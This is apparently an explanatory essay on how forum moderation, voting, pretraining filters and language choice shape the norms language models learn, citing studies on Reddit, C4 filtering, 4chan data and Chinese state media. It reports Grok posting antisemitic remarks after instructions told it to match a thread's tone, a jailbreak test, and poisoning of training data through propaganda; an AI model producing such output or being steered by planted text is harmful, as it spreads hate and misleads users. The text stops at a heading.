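XiaoIce and Lee Luda both took much of their character from young women, but for XiaoIce, Microsoft had first looked for users who didn't swear or bully. Lee Luda's case also makes it harder to blame hostile chatbots entirely on anonymous posters and public arguments, because people say some prejudiced things to a partner or close friend that they would never post on a forum. Still, some users were trying to provoke Lee Luda, so its worst replies don't show how common such remarks were in the messages it learned from.

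### Rules and removals

Most of the conversation in a training corpus comes from sites with rules. On Reddit, volunteer moderators write and enforce the rules of each community, and members usually have no formal say. Wikipedia's editors mostly decide by consensus, and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange elects its moderators. A corpus that combines these sites reflects the decisions of people who gained their authority in different ways.

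Moderation rules filter out more than rudeness. Reddit's science community, r/science, removes personal anecdotes from people without professional expertise, and r/legaladvice treats anecdotes as off-topic. Many people may have answered a question about a disease on r/science by describing their own illness and had their comments removed. A model that learned about scientific discussion mainly from r/science might therefore underestimate how often people respond this way.

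Removal can also hide the way a community enforces its norms. Suppose someone posts an insult, and a moderator deletes it before anyone answers. The moderator has objected to the insult, but the corpus contains no words of objection for a model to imitate. If three people object before the moderator acts, the moderator may remove the insult and leave their replies, which then appear without the comment they were answering. A well-moderated forum can teach a model to avoid insults while giving it few examples of how to answer one. This may partly explain why disagreement was so scarce in the Reddit threads that Baheti and colleagues studied, although they didn't test it.

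The record also depends on when someone copies the page. An archive that saves comments within seconds keeps many that moderators later remove, while one that saves the page a month later has only removal notices in their place. Two corpora from the same forum can therefore preserve different norms. A model can also learn from the notices, which may be why Google's base model answered a question about terrorism with "Why was it removed?"

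When a platform bans a community, it removes a group of speakers along with their shared jokes, vocabulary and opinions. On the repertoire view, this should affect a model more than deleting the same number of comments from across the site, because a model needs enough examples of a kind of speaker to imitate it well. But a ban doesn't affect existing copies of the community's posts, and its members may continue on another site that developers also collect.

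### Where moderators and members disagree

Moderators decide what stays, which matters more when they want different things from other members of their communities. In *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) surveyed 2,769 Reddit users about 2,151 communities. They asked about nine values, including the quality of content, the diversity of members, safety from harassment, and democracy, which here means members' input into moderators' decisions. For each value, users described the current state of their community and said whether they wanted it to change. They also ranked the values by importance.

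Communities usually ranked quality of content first and size and democracy last, but their rankings varied a great deal. News communities, for example, ranked trustworthiness 2.62 places higher than meme-sharing communities did. Safety varied most, ranking first in 171 communities and last in 176. These two counts probably exaggerate the differences. Only 404 communities had three or more responses, so many of the extreme results must reflect the opinion of one or two people.

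Members of the same community also disagreed about how safe it currently was, and their opinions differed 47 percent more on this than on the other values. Weld and colleagues think that members who have experienced harassment probably see the community differently from those who haven't, though the survey didn't ask about past abuse. If so, most members can find a community friendly while a few find it hostile, and a model trained on the majority's comments can reflect the majority's view.

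The clearest difference between moderators and other members concerned democracy.

| | Other members | Moderators |
|---|---|---|
| How democratic the community is now (11-point scale) | 6.51 | 5.57 |
| Desired change (−1 is less democracy, +1 is more) | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Rank of democracy among the nine values (1 is most important) | 5.84 | 7.22 |

In the middle row, the average moderator wants slightly more democracy, and the average member wants more than that. Weld and colleagues summarize this difference by saying that moderators want their communities to be 56.7 percent less democratic than other members do, which could be misread as saying that moderators want to reduce members' influence. However, moderators were about twice as likely as other members to want less democracy.

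In a survey, moderators ranked safety, diversity and members' engagement with one another higher than other members did, and were keener to improve safety and trustworthiness. If they act on these preferences, the comments that remain will be somewhat safer than other members would have chosen. The survey covered what people said they wanted but not what moderators removed, so it can't show how large this effect is. Moderators may care more about safety because they see the worst comments before deleting them. If so, other members might agree with them after seeing the same comments.

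### What votes do to a corpus

On many platforms, readers who never comment can still vote, which is one of the few ways their opinions can influence a corpus.

In the invented town, 900 of the forum's 990 comments approve of mocking newcomers, but only 250 of its 1,000 readers do. Suppose the forum introduces voting, and every reader upvotes the comments they agree with and downvotes the rest. Each hostile comment then scores −500, with 250 votes for and 750 against, while each welcoming comment scores +500. A developer who keeps only comments with positive scores will discard all 900 hostile comments and keep the 90 welcoming ones.

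In this case, voting corrects the influence of ten people who write too much, but it also removes an opinion that a quarter of the readers hold. If 510 readers had approved of mockery instead of 250, the same rule would have kept every hostile comment and removed every welcoming one. Selecting text by score turns a small majority among the voters into unanimity in the corpus, much as setting a model's temperature to zero makes it always choose the most likely option.

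Votes are an imperfect record of what readers think, because many readers don't vote and those who do can vote only on the comments they see. Platforms often show high-scoring comments first, so comments that take an early lead get more readers and more votes. They probably also get more replies.

Developers have used Reddit votes as a sign of quality in several ways. OpenAI built GPT-2's corpus from pages linked on Reddit, using only links with a score of at least three. Microsoft trained DialogRPT on Reddit data to predict which replies would score well, so that a chatbot could choose among possible answers. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 pairs of replies from 18 Reddit communities and treats the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the better one. To allow for the advantage of posting early, it includes a pair only if the higher-scoring reply was posted later.

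### What Reddit communities reward

In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2026) examined 16,000 Reddit comments, half from 2016 and half from 2022, drawn from the top 5 percent by score in each of 80 large communities. They gave GPT-4o each comment, the one it replied to and a description of the community, and asked for up to three keywords explaining why people had voted for the comment. They then combined similar keywords into 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022.

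Humor was the most widespread value. It appeared in all 80 communities in 2016 and in every one except r/legaladvice in 2022. Being relatable was almost as widespread, and GPT-4o applied that label to nearly half of the comments. Most values appeared in far fewer communities, such as inclusivity, which appeared in only 14.

Two people checked GPT-4o's keywords for 160 comments and found that 77 percent fitted. A larger problem is that the researchers extracted keywords only from popular comments. Reddit users may joke just as often in comments that nobody votes for, so the results show popular comments are often funny but not that being funny makes them popular.

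The study did compare the kindness of popular and ordinary comments. It used existing software to score how supportive, agreeable and polite comments were. In 2016, this combined score was statistically significantly related to votes in 59 communities, and in 45 of them kinder comments were less likely to be popular. In 2022, the same was true in 41 of 50 communities. Kinder comments did better in a few communities, including r/aww, where people share pictures of cute animals, and r/science in 2016.

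These results don't show that Reddit rewards cruelty, because a joke or a useful fact may score low on all three measures without being unkind. GPT-4o judged only 135 of the 16,000 comments unworthy of their votes, most often because they were offensive or attacked someone. But the researchers had left out comments that moderators or their authors had removed, and some communities on the original list had since been banned. The remaining comments had therefore satisfied both moderators and voters. A developer who selects text by votes will get fewer insults than Reddit users write, but not necessarily more politeness.

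Votes also seemed to reflect the rules that communities enforced. Personal stories were a common reason for popularity in 2022, but this reason never appeared in GPT-4o's explanations for comments in r/science or r/legaladvice, where the rules discourage such stories. Voters there may share the moderators' preferences, or they may never have seen the personal stories because moderators had already removed them.

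### Whether models recognize what a community values

The repertoire view implies that a model can learn the norms of many communities and use the right ones in context. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested a model's related ability to tell which comments a particular community will like. They collected 75,000 comments posted in 15 Reddit communities in 2016 and early 2017. Half scored in the top 5 percent of their community, and the other half in the bottom 70 percent.

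The researchers measured success on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For models that give each comment a score, the figure is the chance that a randomly chosen popular comment scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing the less toxic comment | 0.45 |
| DialogRPT | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, given only the comment | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, also told about the community | 0.61 |
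| GPT-4o, also shown the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small model trained on examples, with the same context | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, a text classifier trained on all 15 communities | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained separately for each community | 0.74 |

Telling GPT-4o which community it was judging did little to improve its judgments. Without more careful prompting, general-purpose assistants missed over 80 percent of the comments people had liked. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short jokes, casual swearing and references only members would understand. It also overrated comments that sounded authoritative but didn't meet the standards of expert communities such as r/AskHistorians.

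The researchers suspect that safety training has taught assistants to confuse what people like with what is inoffensive. This would fit the later-training view, but they didn't compare the assistants with their base models, so they can't tell whether post-training caused the problem.

The wording of the task may also explain part of the result. The basic prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5 percent by score, but half of the test comments were. A model that relied on the 5 percent figure would lean heavily toward answering no and miss many popular comments, even if it had learned a lot about the community. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the small trained model also had to choose between two labels and did considerably better.

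Training a separate classifier for each community gave better results, which *VASTU* interprets as evidence that no single standard of quality fits them all. But for the best classifier, the advantage was only 0.01. A single classifier trained on all 15 communities did almost as well, even without labels showing where each comment came from. Perhaps the communities' preferences overlap more than their reputations suggest. Or perhaps the classifier could recognize the community from the comment itself, as the repertoire view would predict.

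These results are limited evidence about current systems. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, two of the assistants in the test, are far less capable than the best models of late 2026. Judging comments also differs from writing them, so a model might imitate a community's jokes convincingly but fail to predict which will be popular. No model could have scored perfectly, because votes depend partly on when and where a comment appears.

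### Grok's extremist posts in July 2025

Removals and votes usually affect a model months before anyone uses it. They can affect Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, within minutes, because it reads posts on X while answering people there. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI published an explanation four days later. It said that the underlying language model was not at fault, and blamed a change to the software that prepared Grok's input on X. For 16 hours, this change had restored some old instructions. They told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who were politically correct, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human in an engaging way. According to xAI, Grok therefore followed the earlier posts in a thread even when they were extremist, instead of refusing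 or answering responsibly.

If this account is right, the incident supports the repertoire view. The same model behaved very differently when its instructions changed and the posts in its context had more influence. Post-training had not removed its ability to write like an extremist, and an ordinary thread on X was enough to prompt it to do so.

xAI had an interest in blaming a software change for its failure, because blaming the model would have been more damaging. Its staff also wrote the instructions that told Grok to adopt the thread's tone. A few days before the incident, the company had separately told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and it deleted that line on July 8. The extremist opinions came from the thread, but both the thread and the developers' instructions helped determine whose norms Grok expressed.

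xAI removed the old code and said that it had restructured the system to prevent further abuse. A week after the incident, it reported a related problem in Grok 4, its newest model. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found jokes about the incident and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. The company changed the instructions again, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

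## What developers filter out before training

Developers can filter out a comment before training even if moderators and voters approved of it. Most developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard most of it. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, contains 156 billion tokens filtered from 1.4 trillion tokens of English web text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that the filters behind a newer corpus, DCLM-Baseline, kept only 2.1 percent of the Common Crawl text they were run on.

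Much of the discarded text is repetitive, duplicated or in a language the developer doesn't want. But word blocklists, toxicity and quality classifiers, and language identification also affect whose speech remains.

### Word blocklists

C4 discarded any page containing a word on a blocklist originally used to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The paper's counts imply that the blocklist removed about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the text, because the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the others.

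This kind of filter is especially likely to remove long conversations, because one person's swearing can get the whole thread removed, including everyone else's replies. If one forum comment in a hundred contains a listed word, independently of the other comments, a thread of ten comments has about a 10 percent chance of removal, and a thread of a hundred has a 63 percent chance.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the documents the list removed into 50 groups by topic. Only 31 percent of the documents fell into groups that were largely sexual, while other groups concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Among the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. In a sample they read, 22 percent of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were harmless. Several of the harmless documents discussed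 same-sex marriage or dating.

The researchers also estimated which variety of English each document used. Their classifier was trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places the tweets came from, so its labels indicate resemblance to the language of certain areas, not an author's race.

| Variety of English | Removed by the blocklist | Share of the documents left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
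| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, give a reason to treat the 42 percent figure with caution. They used the same classifier to find African American Language, their term for the variety, and asked three native speakers to read 1,054 of the C4 texts it selected. Where the classifier was at least 90 percent confident, the readers found features of the variety in only 23 percent of those texts. Many of the texts without such features were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The true removal rate for African American Language could therefore be higher or lower than 42 percent.

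The blocklist is also not the main reason that African American Language is so scarce. By Deas and colleagues' count, about one document in 1,300 in C4 uses it, and without the blocklist the figure would be one in 880. Among the twelve corpora they examined, the share was highest, at 0.18 percent, in RedPajama-v2, which is only lightly filtered. It was 0.007 percent in the original RedPajama and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. Thirteen of the 16 automated filters they tested were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. But they suspect that the choice of sources matters more than filtering, because transcripts of everyday speech are rare online. On this point their evidence favors the majority view over the gatekeeper view.

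The text that remains may also be misleading. About 12 percent of the C4 documents that the classifier selected share phrases with hip hop lyrics. Where the readers did find features of the variety, they thought 51 percent of the texts were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were posts by companies imitating the way young Black Americans talk. A model could learn a caricature of these speakers from such text, which may be one source of the stereotypes that Sourati and colleagues describe.

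### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier scores a passage by how likely people are to find it insulting, profane or threatening. Jigsaw's Perspective API, a widely used example, was trained on forum comments labeled by annotators. The developer picks a cutoff and removes passages that score above it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that a cutoff of 0.9 removed 5 percent of C4, while a cutoff of 0.3 removed 39 percent. Both cutoffs are within the range that Perspective's documentation recommends.

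The choice of classifier also affects what developers filter out. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested two word lists and three toxicity classifiers on web pages that mention named people. The classifier that the developers of the Pile corpus had used flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that another corpus's classifier flagged. Word lists differ as well, and the most frequent matches for a list of hate speech terms included "slave" and "married to".

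Both lists and all three classifiers removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than mentions of Western men. For C4's blocklist, the rates were 4.2 and 2.3 percent. Pornographic actors were the largest occupational group among the Western women removed, so part of the gap comes from filters working as intended. These figures also describe the people mentioned in a text, who often didn't write it.

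A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), looked at sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's blocklist flagged 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the ones that filters had flagged. A toxicity classifier had flagged one of these, an explanation of how doctors examine warts. But the researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the students would probably object less often to a filter's typical decisions.

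One of the audited filters, HateBERT, was trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. A developer who uses it applies Reddit's decisions about its own communities to text from the whole web.

### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier keeps pages that resemble text the developer chose as examples of good writing. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt OpenAI's classifier for GPT-3, using Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit as the examples. They used it to score 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools.

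Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. All of the articles were written for the same kind of publication, so the comparison is fairer than one between, say, blogs and newspapers. However, it compares schools rather than individual students, and teachers may have edited some of the articles. The sample also includes only schools that used a particular website template.

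In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, the filter scored a piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using words like "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. Forum replies are short and full of these words, so a filter of this kind probably removes conversation more often than articles on the same subject. The scores also didn't match other ideas of quality, such as literary prizes or the factual reliability of news sources.

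Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, extended the test to 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. They paired each description with another page from the same site and ran ten quality and language filters on those other pages. To compare classifiers, they identified which pages would remain if a developer kept only the top-scoring 10 percent, and which would be lost if the developer removed only the bottom 10 percent. A filter whose scores were unrelated to occupation would keep or remove about 10 percent of the pages from each occupation.

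The classifier that favored pages popular on Reddit kept 43 percent of game developers' pages in the stricter test and removed 31 percent of home inspectors' pages in the looser one. A classifier based on Wikipedia favored pages by sopranos and conductors, and removed about a fifth of the pages by wedding planners and self-described "mommas". These differences mostly follow subject matter, since Wikipedia has many articles about classical music and few about planning a wedding. But people in different occupations also give different advice and find different behavior normal. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality classifiers.

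Nearly all the filters favored individuals over organizations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organizations can pay for editors. The rules that Google DeepMind used for its model Gopher, for example, removed 28.3 percent of organizations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'. Company pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. Personal writing therefore survives filtering more often than product listings, even if it survives less often than journalism. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that text posted in public comment sections can also survive curation into training data.

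Quality classifiers don't reliably remove hostility. When Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one to favor pages popular on Reddit, it kept 55 percent of all sentences but 69 percent of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. Longpre and colleagues found a possible reason in the Pile, where books had some of the highest quality scores and also the most profane and sexual content.

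### Language identification

A developer building an English corpus needs software to decide which pages are in English. C4 kept a page only if the software gave at least a 99 percent probability that it was in English. This removes most of the non-English web, but it can also remove some people's English writing.

Lucy and colleagues tested four language identification programs on pages that one of the programs had already judged likely to be English. One program, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the pages switched between languages or included a translation. On others, the software had mistaken English for another language because of the names of people, places or products. Pages from Asia still had the lowest scores after the researchers accounted for topic and length, although a country's wealth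 made no significant difference.

Filtering for English may leave a corpus with less of the English that people use alongside another language, and with fewer examples of the norms in those conversations. Most language filters judge a whole document at once, so developers could keep more of this text by judging each paragraph separately.

### Whether removing hostile text helps

Counting what a filter removes can't show how the filter changes a model. Longpre and colleagues tested that effect by training 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile. Some versions left out text above a certain toxicity score, some left out the least toxic pages, and others left out low-quality text.

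The researchers gave the models prompts designed to provoke offensive replies and used Perspective to score the replies for toxicity. They also trained each model further on labeled examples and tested how well it recognized toxic text. Models trained on text heavily filtered for toxicity wrote the least toxic replies but were the worst at recognizing toxic text. Models trained on a corpus with its least toxic pages removed were the best at recognizing it.

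Filtering also affected tasks unrelated to toxicity. The table shows the change in question-answering accuracy relative to a model trained on all of C4 (here without the blocklist).

| Text removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages | 92% | +1.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
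| Low quality, medium cutoff | 73% | +1.2% |

Longpre and colleagues suggest that toxicity filters may have lowered accuracy simply by leaving less text to train on. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the quality filter in the last row removed about as much text as the 0.5 toxicity filter, yet accuracy rose. Quality filtering also made the models' replies more toxic, as did removing the highest-quality text, which suggests that a single quality score is a poor guide to what a model will learn.

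When the researchers removed the Pile's social text, about 1 percent of the corpus, toxic output hardly changed. Removing books or general web pages reduced it much more. A model can therefore learn plenty of offensive language from a corpus that contains no text labeled as conversation.

These experiments used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the replies. If Perspective misses a politely phrased insult, a model trained on the filtered text can still learn it, and the test won't count it. The results show that filtering reduces the kind of toxicity Perspective detects, which may not include everything a reader would find hostile.

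### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that developers should judge a corpus by the model that comes out of post-training, because few people use base models directly. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25 percent, and they trained each version twice.

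Li and colleagues reason that a model can represent a concept such as toxicity as a direction in its internal activity, but it has more concepts than independent directions, so some must overlap. If toxic text is rare in the training data, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with unrelated concepts, and suppressing it will damage those concepts too. In a tiny artificial network, they found that a pattern overlapped less with others when it appeared more often in training. In Olmo-1B, adding 4chan text to the training data made toxicity easier to detect from the model's internal activity.

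They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The most effective was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with one whose training data was 10 percent 4chan text. The toxicity scores come from two sets of test prompts and run from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means more damage to its general ability.

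| Method | Toxicity, C4 only | Loss, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 and 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 and 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 and 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 and 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 and 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 and 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 and 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 and 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 and 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 and 7.1 | 3.23 |
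| Training on example answers | 39.3 and 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 and 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 and 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 and 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without any correction, the model that had seen 4chan was clearly worse. With weak steering, it became less toxic than the C4 model with medium steering, and its loss was lower. This is the best support for the claim that toxic training text makes a model easier to correct with less harm to its performance. But at the same steering strength, the 4chan model always had the higher loss, so the advantage depends on needing less steering. The benefit was also small for training on example answers, a common part of post-training, but considerable for training on preferences.

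Under steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text increased to 10 percent, then rose at higher shares. Li and colleagues don't recommend 10 percent to other developers, because the best amount probably depends on the model and the corpus. They also tested the models on 200 prompts designed to bypass safety measures. With strong steering, the prompts succeeded 38.5 percent of the time against the 4chan model and 46 percent against the other, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

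4chan text is more toxic than C4, but it is also conversation, with slang, jokes and arguments that C4 may lack. Training a model on the same amount of polite forum conversation would show whether hostility itself made the difference.

Longpre et al. and Li et al. agree that training a base model on more toxic text makes it write more toxic replies but recognize toxicity better. Filtering is therefore most useful if people will use the model without further correction, or if someone might remove the correction later. If a developer can reliably control the model after pretraining, keeping some hostile text may help. This fits the repertoire view, because a model that can recognize a hostile speaker is easier to steer away from imitating one.

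### Later tests and the problem of size

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* describes a very small experiment from 2026 in which small models were trained on a corpus where 3.39 percent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced social bias and slightly reduced performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences, as a control, reduced performance by a similar amount but reduced bias less, which suggests that the toxic sentences themselves contributed to the bias.

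Developers can also rewrite hostile sentences while keeping their meaning. In the same experiment, rewriting improved performance slightly but barely reduced bias, perhaps because the rewriting model introduced biases of its own. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports a larger effect on toxicity. GPT2-XL's probability of producing toxic output fell from 0.42 to 0.18. Rewriting keeps the subject of a conversation but replaces the speaker's way of talking, so a model trained on the rewritten text may partly learn the rewriting model's norms.

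Filtering seems to work better against dangerous knowledge than against toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological weapons kept models ignorant of the subject even after attempts to undo the safeguard, and contrasts this result with the weaker results of filtering for toxicity. The difference is probably because a model needs particular facts to help make a weapon, but can learn to be rude from a few examples or from ordinary fiction.

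The largest of these newer tests measured how well models predict text, not how toxic their output is. Mohri and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, repeating the text many times. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but large models with enough training did better with the unfiltered sample. Even documents with their words in random order eventually helped. The researchers estimate that a developer using all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations before filtering stopped being worthwhile, roughly 700 times what it would take to train a trillion-parameter model on the collection once.

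If Mohri and colleagues are right, developers will have less reason to filter for performance as computing power grows, and quality classifiers may have less influence over whose writing a model learns from. Developers might still filter for safety. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text and answered standard test questions, so their results can't show what norms a model would learn from the unfiltered web.

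The experiments on toxic text all used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, while the Llama model whose outlook Lopez-Sola and colleagues studied has 70 billion. A larger model might learn to recognize hostility from much less of it, in which case adding 4chan text would help little. It might also imitate hostile speakers more convincingly. Companies that train the largest models could test this, but they publish little about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found no description of how developers filtered harmful text for GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 or DeepSeek-V3.

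## How the language of the text and of the question changes the norms

Most of these filtering experiments used English text, but people talk to chatbots in many languages, and one model can apply different norms in each. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a model that condemned the parents when it judged the story in English but supported them when it judged a Chinese translation.

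### Why one model gives different answers

Different people write in each language, so the language of a question is a clue to who is speaking. A question in Chinese leads the model to draw more on people who write in Chinese. Their norms may differ from those of people who write in English, or different kinds of posts may have been deleted from their conversations.

Chinese and English also share few tokens, so what a model learns from Chinese text carries over only partly to English.

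The amount of training text also varies greatly between languages. EuroLLM was built for European languages, yet about half of its training text is English, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026). Another 27 percent is in German, French, Spanish, Italian or Portuguese, and all the other European languages together make up at most 9 percent. Developers have little incentive to change this, according to *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026). Scores on tests that don't depend on a particular language rise mainly with the total cost of training, and a model can often do well on them by reasoning in English. Developers can therefore raise these scores without adding much text in other languages, though the model will understand the cultures behind those languages less well.

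A model trained mostly on English text may also represent ideas in a form close to English, even when it reads and writes another language. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) describes English as a "first language" that dominates the others.

These causes have opposing effects. Suppose 80 percent of the text about a government in a small local language praises it, 30 percent of the English text about it does, and there is nine times as much English text. A model that kept the languages entirely separate would praise the government 80 percent of the time in the small language and 30 percent of the time in English. A model that pooled all the text would praise it 35 percent of the time in both. Separate text and vocabularies push a real model toward the first result, while an English common ground pushes it toward the second.

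### Official wording in Chinese web text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that a state can influence models through the text available in a language. Its six studies concern state-coordinated media, the paper's term for news that a government has scripted or selected. For China, the studies used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

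The first study compared these articles with nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Two research assistants read pairs just above the cutoff and judged that in 86 and 95 percent of them, one text had copied from the other or both had copied from a common source.

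About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the name. Pages about soccer and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

The researchers also note that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to one. The Wikipedia count includes only pages with a Wikipedia address, and removing duplicates from CulturaX may have deleted some of those pages while keeping copies on other sites. When the researchers searched all sites for Wikipedia's wording, as they had for the state's, the ratio was about 12 to one.

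Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, although the researchers probably missed some. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages contain official passages among other material rather than full reprints. Some sites have to carry the scripts, but Waight and colleagues think standard official phrases more often spread across the Chinese internet without a direct order.

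This text is mostly widely circulated news, not conversation. A military forum is one of the ten largest sources of Chinese text in CulturaX, but none of the ten sites with the most matches is a forum. Those ten sites supply less than 1 percent of the matches, so some of the rest may be comments that repeat official phrases. Still, a model learns from such text mainly how officials and newspapers describe the government, and much less about how people in China answer an insult or a request for help.

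The second study tested whether commercial models had seen this material. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. Each model completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word. That was at least as often as it completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages, even though the researchers estimated that the state-coordinated phrases were harder to predict.

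### From scripted news to a model's answers

The third study changed the training text directly. The researchers started with Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and trained three copies of it further on different kinds of Chinese text. The first copy was trained on scripted news, and the second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. The third was trained on ordinary web pages. All three copies then had the same post-training in English.

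GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training. The copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favorable to the government in almost 80 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered no and described China's system as a form of democracy.

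The effect was strongest in Chinese but spread to other languages. The spread was largest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which is also how they rank by tokens shared with the simplified Chinese of the articles. English answers changed too.

This experiment probably exaggerates the effect scripted news has in an ordinary pretraining run, because later examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones, and this model was trained on the scripted news after nearly everything else. The experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, but not how much it changed any commercial model.

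If the same thing happened to commercial models, their answers should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell which language each came from. Nine research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese version as more favorable 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent, close to chance, for questions that weren't about China.

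With a language model as the judge, the figures for questions about China were 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for a smaller Claude model and 88.2 percent for a larger one. The larger models therefore had larger gaps between the languages. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but the results for Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

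The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and the result was similar. In a sample of political requests to ChatGPT from Chinese-speaking users, half were for text to use in schoolwork or a job, while 30 percent were for information or an opinion. A favorable tone in an answer could therefore end up in essays and office documents, and some of those may reach later training data.

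The sixth study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the people who speak its language. The researchers asked four commercial models about each country's leaders and institutions in both the local language and English. The less free a country's press was, on an index by Reporters Without Borders, the more the local-language answers tended to favor those in power. Where the press was freest, the answers were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the local language.

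### More innocent explanations

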